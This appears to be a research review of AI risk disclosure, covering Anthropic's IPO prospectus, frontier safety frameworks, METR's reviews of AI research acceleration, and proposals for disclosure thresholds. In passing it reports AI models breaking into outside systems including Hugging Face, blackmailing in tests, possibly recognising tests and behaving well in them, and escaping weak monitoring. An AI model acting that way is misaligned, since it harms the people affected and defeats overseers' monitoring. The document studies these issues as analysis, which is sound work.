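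There are defensible reasons for leaving the numbers out. An employee's estimate isn't the company's, and Anthropic would have had to choose among very different ones. Amodei's range was already public, so investors could find it. A figure in the prospectus might also have suggested more precision than anyone has. But Anthropic could still have stated that senior staff had published estimates above 10%, which is an easily verified fact about the company.

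Investors might not have known how to use the number anyway. An investor who expects a company to fail can bet against its shares, but could not collect on a bet that humanity will end. Share prices can reflect the chance of a smaller disaster because markets, courts and a company to sue would still exist afterward. Investors have little financial reason to demand a better estimate for the worst outcomes, so a rule designed around their needs is unlikely to produce one.

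The same prospectus contains Anthropic's accounts, where the likelihood tiers do apply to lawsuits, such as the one brought by authors whose books the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle that suit for $1.5 billion. No rule required the company to judge the likelihood of a catastrophe in the same way before warning of one.

### Candor or legal protection

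Mills called the filing "unusually candid", and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) described its disclosures as unusually exhaustive. These descriptions have some merit. Before selling shares, Anthropic told potential buyers that its product could help people make weapons, that its safeguards were incomplete, and that it might become worse at checking whether its models were safe. The companies in the 2025 study of annual reports had written nothing comparable.

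Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and came to nearly the opposite view. Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. Mowshowitz thought the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it downplayed the danger "quite a lot". Much of the rest was repetitive boilerplate.

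The two readings mostly compare Anthropic's disclosure with different things. Anthropic disclosed much more than other companies do in their filings, but somewhat less than its own staff say in public.

Legal protection could explain both. The State of AI pointed out before the filing that talk of existential risk had done Anthropic little harm, and had even helped set it apart from competitors, but that its officers and directors would now have to sign a document about it. Once employees have said publicly that AI might kill everyone, omitting the risk would be legally dangerous, and so would describing it in a way that later looks wrong. A careful lawyer would mention it once, attribute it to others and attach conditions, which is close to what Anthropic did.

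A better test of candor is whether readers learned anything they couldn't already have known. The most striking passages do less well on that test, because Anthropic had announced before October that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, and had published the blackmail results in 2025. Repeating such facts in a prospectus does the company little harm, while omitting them would expose it to a lawsuit. The filing is still useful because it put the admissions in one document, where false statements carry heavy penalties, and because readers can compare it with later filings.

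Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. A week earlier, the company had filed an amendment announcing that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The risk warnings did not deter buyers, but buyers may still have considered them, since anyone following the industry had heard most of them before and could have allowed for them in the price.

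OpenAI will have to write its own list of risk warnings. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*) but had not published a prospectus by early December. In August its finance chief told staff that the company would list its shares in 2027 or sooner (Dina (2026), *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). SEC rules require it to make the prospectus public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Its lawyers will be able to consult Anthropic's text, and if they borrow the sentence about existential risk, wording that was almost unique in October 2026 will start to become boilerplate. It would be harder for them to copy an account of OpenAI's own incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

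## What AI developers' safety reports disclose

Developers publish what they know about dangerous capabilities mainly in two kinds of document. A system card comes out with a new model and describes the tests the developer ran on it. A risk report, which Anthropic publishes every few months, covers the company's models together, including some it has not released. Accounting researchers could compare a company's note about a lawsuit with court records and the final settlement, but no court decides whether a model was dangerous. Outsiders therefore have to check a safety report against the developer's own policy, its later statements, and the judgment of evaluators who have seen the developer's private evidence.

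### What the policies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the paper's ideal policy, a company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then sets measurable thresholds in pairs, so that if a model reaches a certain level of danger, the safeguards must reach a certain level of effectiveness. If they can't, the company pauses.

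The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing promise on each criterion would score 51%, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything.

Combining the best promises from all twelve companies would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, but that methods for analyzing AI risk may still need to be developed.

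Most companies also scored near zero on committing to look for dangers outside their predefined categories. A company that tests only for weapons and hacking will have no findings to disclose about other dangers. Most avoided firm commitments, for example by writing that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Some revised policies were weaker than the ones they replaced. Without a record of what changed and why, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

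The scores measure what companies wrote, and their conduct may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for any commitment, whatever its quality, so a company could raise its score by adding text, much as companies lengthen their risk factors to satisfy judges. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped write the scoring study, so a low score may partly mean that a company disagrees with that proposal. Cases where a model came close to a threshold are better evidence of how companies use their policies.

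### Safeguards without a finding

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with weapons and better protection against theft of the model. The company said it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. It had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. The model clearly helped with the written plans, but the scores don't show whether the participants could have carried them out.

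OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate other software. It treated the agent as High for biological and chemical weapons, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies put the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, much as the FASB's 2008 draft would have made companies disclose any lawsuit they had not found to be remote. This is a sensible rule for safeguards, because waiting for proof of danger would leave a dangerous model unprotected. It is less useful for disclosure, because "we cannot rule it out" could describe a 15% or an 85% chance. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer also has little reason to pay for the expensive trial that would narrow the range.

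Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was still acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Two months later, Anthropic stated as fact in its prospectus that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help people make such weapons. This statement was firmer than the one that accompanied Opus 4, but investors received it 17 months later.

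In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a flaw in its own safety case, an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous requests. It had not noticed the gap before, and it raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. SB 53's duty to report incidents would not have covered the gap unless someone had been hurt, but Anthropic had a risk report due anyway.

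OpenAI went further in August 2026, when it rated its unreleased Astra model Critical for cyberattacks. Under the 2025 version of its framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. A finding about hacking can be much firmer than one about building a biological weapon, because testers can watch a model hack a practice network, but nobody can lawfully finish an experiment in making such a weapon.

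The rating set back OpenAI, which reportedly paused some internal work on the model. It is fairly strong evidence that a developer will sometimes disclose that it has crossed its own threshold. But OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, so the company could hardly have called the danger remote. The rating may also appeal to customers who want to find flaws in their own networks. It therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would be as frank about a dangerous capability that no one else had noticed and no customer wanted.

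### Asking the staff

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If each model helps build a better one sooner, people outside the company have less time to find out what each model can do. Anthropic first measured this ability with sets of research tasks, but its models came to solve nearly all of them. The tests became *saturated*, meaning they could no longer show whether a new model was slightly or vastly better than the last. Anthropic then relied more on asking its employees.

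One of its system cards reported that staff who used the model heavily thought it had multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of more than three, according to wunan in *wunan's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. A participant in the thread didn't believe the figures, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR had found this in a 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI but thought they had been about 20% faster. The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

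In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. If 20 employees answer and none thinks the model could replace a researcher, the share of all employees who think it could might still be as high as 14%. The employees might also all be wrong in the same direction.

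Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The survey was small enough for one answer to matter, and the error favored the company's conclusion. METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence that had appeared since the model's release supported it. With only the report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed.

METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had mainly considered whether AI could automate research completely, although AI might greatly accelerate research well before that. Within months, such acceleration had become the main issue.

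By October 2026, employees answering informal emoji polls on the company's Slack said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who works 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to run.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how the two speeds are related. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. In the calculation, a model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into its training and how efficiently the developer uses it. If computing power grows only as fast as before, efficiency must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally for finding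 improvements, so tripling the rate of improvement with the same number of experiments takes nine times the labor (9^½ = 3). New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to about 10 times.

That is close to the employees' 12, so their answers are compatible with a doubling. But slightly different assumptions would have given 5 or 20, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

### Anthropic's research threshold in 2026

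According to Cotra's summary, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect its AI to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than, for example, extra computing power. Because an expected speedup counts as well as an observed one, the first condition is similar to the expected-loss rule for bank loans.

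| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 8 | The new version of the policy takes effect |
| July 15 | Cutoff date for the models in the next risk report |
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes the report and states that AI has not yet doubled the pace of its research |
| October 20 | METR publishes a review of the report's section on misalignment |
| Early November | Anthropic writes in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
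| November 5 | METR estimates that the pace has roughly doubled, and finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold |
| November 9 | Anthropic writes in a system card that its new Mythos 5.2 model has not met the threshold |
| November 10 | Anthropic announces in a second amendment that the company has met it |

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed much that a company trying to look safe would have left out. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also revealed an internal model, "Model 2", that seemed stronger than its best public model and that it did not plan to release, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further admissions, including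 that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and that unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. It added that it was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. In the private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

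The public sentence accurately described the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97, just as investors can't tell the odds of a loss from a note that calls it reasonably possible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

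METR had reviewed another part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

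Anthropic wrote this section as a safety case, a series of numbered claims with evidence for each. One claim was that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic gave four arguments for it and said that each, taken separately, made such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but they add much less if they could all fail for the same reason, such as models recognizing tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic listed more widespread awareness of tests among the section's limitations.

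The October reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders rarely learn whether withheld evidence would support or weaken a company's claims.

For the November study, Anthropic gave METR far more access. From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined forecasts, test scores for unreleased models, and data on computing power and staffing. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

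METR's main measure was a combined score from many benchmarks. Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval reflects the actual probabilities, there was about a 40% chance that the true figure was 2 or more. An accountant would call this reasonably possible and expect a company to disclose it, even though the central estimate was below the threshold of 2.

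The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Drawing on evidence it could not publish, METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

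Whether this crosses the threshold depends partly on how one reads the policy. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Anthropic would not meet a threshold that required AI by itself to double the pace, but under Cotra's summary AI only has to be a plausible cause.

The result also depends on the baseline. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and METR warned that Anthropic may have been relatively slow before late 2025. If an earlier period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. Cotra concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

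Anthropic agreed on November 10, but on different grounds. In the amended prospectus, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based its decision on the models it expects to build and how fast it is advancing overall, not on the behavior of its existing models. One day earlier, in the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic had called its assessment of that model uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the system card covers a single model and the prospectus covers where the company's research is going.

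Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". That is a fair account of the evidence, and the uncertainty is a reason to have published the estimate and its range in August, when readers learned only which side of the threshold the estimate fell on.

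### Threshold gaming and its innocent explanations

In these cases, developers have done several things that could be the manipulation Dye's theory predicts, but each also has a legitimate explanation.

Anthropic twice revised the definition of its AI research threshold as its models approached that threshold. In April 2026, it said that readers had found the wording unclear and that the new version did not significantly change the substance. Its August risk report described further updates to the thresholds for AI research and for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had taken effect a week before the report's cutoff date.

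Anthropic's changes to the definition look more like an attempt to fix it than to manipulate it, though the timing looks bad. Nobody had measured this kind of acceleration before, so early definitions were bound to need work. Anthropic also described the changes at the front of the report, and a company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold would be unlikely to have included expected progress in the definition.

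A change in February 2026 probably mattered more. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be sure of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this requirement with more flexible responses, and that an executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". An Anthropic employee defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adding that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might.

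Critics can reasonably call this a broken promise, but it may also have made disclosure easier. If crossing the threshold had obliged Anthropic to stop training its next model, the company would have had a strong incentive to settle on a figure just under it, such as 1.97. With less at stake, it could announce the crossing while it was selling shares.

The company's precautionary statements about weapons in 2025 and research in 2026 both let it act without calling any existing model dangerous. That may be convenient, because a customer or regulator can cite a finding about a named model but not an expectation. The better explanation is that conclusive evidence takes months to collect and harm could occur in the meantime. A reader can partly judge which explanation is right by whether a finding eventually follows, as it did for weapons.

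The timing of publication raises a different suspicion, because the announcement came on November 10, 118 days after the July 15 cutoff. If research was going twice as fast as before, Anthropic made about eight months' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. Anthropic may have needed the autumn's data, because newer internal models made a lasting change look more likely than a one-time jump, according to Brinsa. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company's late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. But the private report had already called a doubling plausible in August.

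Securities law and METR's review may both have led Anthropic to make the announcement sooner. Anthropic was about to sell shares and would have been liable for a misleading prospectus, and it knew what METR was going to publish. Still, it told investors before it priced the shares, whereas Mylan did not tell its shareholders until it had agreed to settle.

Redaction is the most troubling of these practices because it affects the evidence itself. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the information could do that, publishing it would have hurt Anthropic's business and possibly everyone's safety, since faster competitors would leave the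 world even less time. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The company's reason is plausible for research methods and training data. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. The reason is harder to judge there, because readers can't see how much of the analysis would have helped a rival. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. This time it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

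METR's agreement with Anthropic usefully allowed METR to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table describing the important evidence it couldn't discuss. The IASB asks for much the same when a company withholds details of a lawsuit. Mowshowitz goes further, supporting a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report, which lawmakers could read without giving it to competitors.

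### What outsiders cannot see

A decision not to run a test is the hardest form of gaming to detect, because it leaves nothing to find. Saturated tests can have a similar effect without bad intent. Harder tests take time to build, and meanwhile the developer can truthfully state that its tests show no threshold crossing. Only someone inside the company would know whether it was trying to replace the saturated tests quickly.

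Outsiders also can't see models that a developer uses but doesn't release. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, but that including the internal models makes this view untenable. Even METR relied on Anthropic's records and what employees said for its November study. It did not use the unreleased models and had not asked to.

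Outside reviews that appear in a developer's own documents have further limits. For the system card of Mythos 5.1, an earlier model, METR (2026) based its assessment mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this, but readers can't tell what was in the first draft.

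Outsiders can't easily compare one developer with another. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its two thresholds for AI research as not reached, according to FutureSearch. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework counted acceleration that had already happened, while Anthropic's policy also counts acceleration the company expects. Two developers moving at the same speed could therefore follow their own rules and still differ on whether they had reached their thresholds.

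## Proposed triggers for AI disclosure, and whether the risks can be estimated

Several researchers want to replace the companies' own definitions with a common trigger for disclosure. Some of their proposals require a probability of harm, which developers have rarely published. Which proposals would work depends largely on whether developers could estimate that probability reliably.

### What experts want from a threshold

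In the fall of 2024, researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
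|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Companies should tell the public when they exceed a threshold | 0.81 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
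| Exceeding a risk threshold should settle the decision automatically | 0.00 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted thresholds that outsiders can check, but they doubted that anyone can yet measure the risk. They mostly resolved this by treating a high estimate as a reason to investigate. One of the highest-rated statements in the survey, at 1.49, was that a company should examine a model further before release if its estimated risk is too high.

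They also preferred telling officials to telling everyone. If a model exceeded a capability threshold, they wanted the company to inform its board (1.20), an independent public body (1.16) and the government (1.04). Company employees were less supportive of informing a public body, averaging 0.50 compared with 1.33 for the other respondents. All the averages for company employees are multiples of one-twelfth, so the comparison probably includes only about a dozen of them.

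The experts disagreed most about whether to base any thresholds on computing power, the measure California and the EU use to decide which developers their laws cover. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may overstate support for them.

### Turning test scores into a probability of harm

The most detailed attempt to estimate the risk of AI misuse concerns hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack. For each one, they calculated the expected damage per year by multiplying four factors:

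*attackers* × *attempts per attacker* × *chance that an attempt succeeds* × *damage per success*

Suppose 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI increases each of these four numbers by 50%, the damage rises about fivefold, to $101 million, because the increases multiply (1.5⁴ ≈ 5).

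Murray and colleagues asked experts how far AI would change each factor, such as how many more criminals could attempt an attack if a model can solve a certain hacking exercise. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These specialists studied one of the nine scenarios, in which criminals lock the data of small and medium-sized businesses and demand a ransom.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the procedure. The experts first estimate alone, then discuss their estimates as a group, then estimate again. The researchers combine the second set of estimates. Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, which is meant to reduce overconfidence.

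The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the exercises got harder, so they agreed least about the most capable models. One expert, apparently by mistake, estimated a factor for attacks with AI at a third of the figure they had been given for attacks without it.

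Nine experts could not estimate thousands of values, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model simulate five specialists. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures for decisions, which is wise because errors in the factors multiply. If an expert's estimate of each of the four factors is typically off twofold, and the errors are independent, the result will typically be off fourfold. If all four errors go in the same direction, it will be off sixteenfold.

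Hacking is also one of the easier risks to estimate, because criminals attack businesses constantly and researchers can start from records of those attacks. Biological attacks are so rare that an estimate would depend much more on judgment.

### How confident a safety case can be

A developer could instead state how confident it is in its safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this with part of an argument that a model could not help hackers. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true for the conclusion to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard, especially for components that involve predictions, and a full safety case has many more than seven components.

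Confidence in an argument is different from the probability of harm. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to that of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and adds that such predictions are right 95% of the time. Similarly, a developer with 95% confidence in its safety case does not think there is a 5% chance of disaster, because the model might do no harm even if the argument is wrong. If a law required developers to report "the probability that the model is unsafe" without specifying which figure it meant, nobody could compare their answers.

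Developers can also gain confidence by claiming less. The claim that a model has at most a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage is easier to support than the claim that it poses no unacceptable risk. The weaker claim is also more useful to a regulator, because it shows how much risk the developer considers acceptable.

Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to produce, but concluded that trying to produce them improves a safety case. For example, the developer can learn which doubts would most reduce confidence in its conclusion, and investigate those next.

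### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasts of AI progress are among the few expert estimates about AI that can be compared with what happened. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

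Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters but still expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

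Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was a hacking benchmark, the one most relevant to dangerous capabilities, where they underestimated progress by 20 percentage points.

These records suggest that a developer should assume its staff are probably underestimating what the next model will be able to do. They don't show that estimates of harm are also too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A forecaster can therefore underestimate a model's abilities and still be right about how quickly those abilities affect the world.

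### Whether a rough number is better than none

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five developers' safety policies as of early 2025. They work with MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster if anyone builds it with today's understanding. They object that the policies present the companies' beliefs as facts. For instance, Google DeepMind described its precautions as being for models that "pose" severe risks, but it could apply them only to models it had assessed as posing such risks, so the precautions would not cover a danger that its tests missed.

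In their view, the companies also treated test results as an upper limit on what a model could do, although a test shows only a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. In its policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that none of the dangers it had left untested were substantial. But the same policy left out highly persuasive AI on the grounds that nobody understood it well enough.

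Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of, even if the figure is a guess. They point out that NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. Much of the purpose of publishing a developer's figure is to let critics attack it.

A company could abuse this by publishing a low guess that readers mistake for a measurement. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that an uncertain method lets companies get the result they want with "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no one can easily adjust the total. But multiplying these estimates can produce a misleadingly low total. If five assessors each put their step at 50%, the product is about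 3%, although a group able to complete the first four steps would probably have a good chance at the fifth.

Companies also have a legal reason to avoid publishing numerical estimates. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A law that required such estimates could limit their use in court.

The case for publishing a rough number is still stronger than the case against, provided the developer also publishes the range and explains how it arrived at the figure. Without a number, a reader can't tell whether two experts who both call a risk "low" agree. Because Murray and colleagues had numerical estimates, they could see that their experts disagreed mainly about the number of attackers and the damage, and much less about whether an attack would succeed. But an estimate that may be wrong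 by a factor of four is too uncertain to determine on its own whether a developer must disclose.

### A numerical limit on risk

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies decide in advance the most risk they will accept. For example, a company might decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. If an estimate exceeded that limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could be able to stop the release. The proposal is mainly about deciding whether to release a model, but a numerical limit can also trigger disclosure.

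Other industries already use such limits. In the UK, regulators consider a nuclear plant unacceptable if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing a member of the public, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million. But limits vary by industry and country. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable chance ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Lawmakers therefore can't simply copy a figure from elsewhere.

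*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The choice of number matters a lot, because at 10% a year the chance of at least one such attack over ten years would be 65%.

A good limit also has to specify which risks count. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and the blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is close to the old total. A single limit for AI would likewise stop a developer from dividing a large risk into many small ones.

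Choosing a time period is also difficult. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month limit would fit the business year but might miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They also worry about measuring only the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, because every company could then justify a dangerous release by pointing to the others.

Koessler and colleagues support risk limits but don't want companies to rely on them alone, because the risk estimates are so poor. They recommend using the limits to help choose capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on those thresholds. Campos and colleagues similarly want companies to translate their limits into measurable test scores.

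### Confidential early warning

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the duty to report begin when someone discovers a dangerous capability. The paper adapts a practice from software security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

The developer, an outside tester or an independent researcher would send evidence to a coordinator, preferably in the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to whoever could reduce the danger, such as a health agency, a cybersecurity agency or companies that make DNA to order.

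In one of their scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that a model is much better than earlier ones at hacking critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to the coordinator, and the federal cybersecurity agency confirms the result. The developer protects the model against theft and helps the government use it to find and fix weaknesses. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

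O'Brien and colleagues also explain why people might not report. Companies fear that officials will leak their trade secrets. Testers may be unsure whether proving a capability is legal, for example if it requires making a banned substance. If definitions are vague, a company worried about penalties might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one worried about losing legal protection might report too little.

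The proposal dates from June 2024, when a presidential order, since withdrawn, required developers to report some test results to the federal government. California's confidential channel under SB 53 has some of the same features, but the law does not require a developer to report a dangerous capability as soon as it finds one.

### A public risk statement

Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus. Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti considers Anthropic's disclosures under this law inadequate because they describe its efforts rather than the results.

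Chakravorti keeps a register of 103 AI risks, drawn from investigations, court cases and other records, and suggests checking the prospectus against it. Its cases include a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, and doctors in Poland whose skills declined because they relied on AI. A public risk statement would also have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

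The proposal would fill a gap in what securities filings cover, but it is better suited to harms that have already occurred than to early signs of a catastrophe. A statement published on a fixed date could miss a finding made the following week, and a private company would not publish a prospectus for the statement to accompany.

### Evidence of danger instead of a probability

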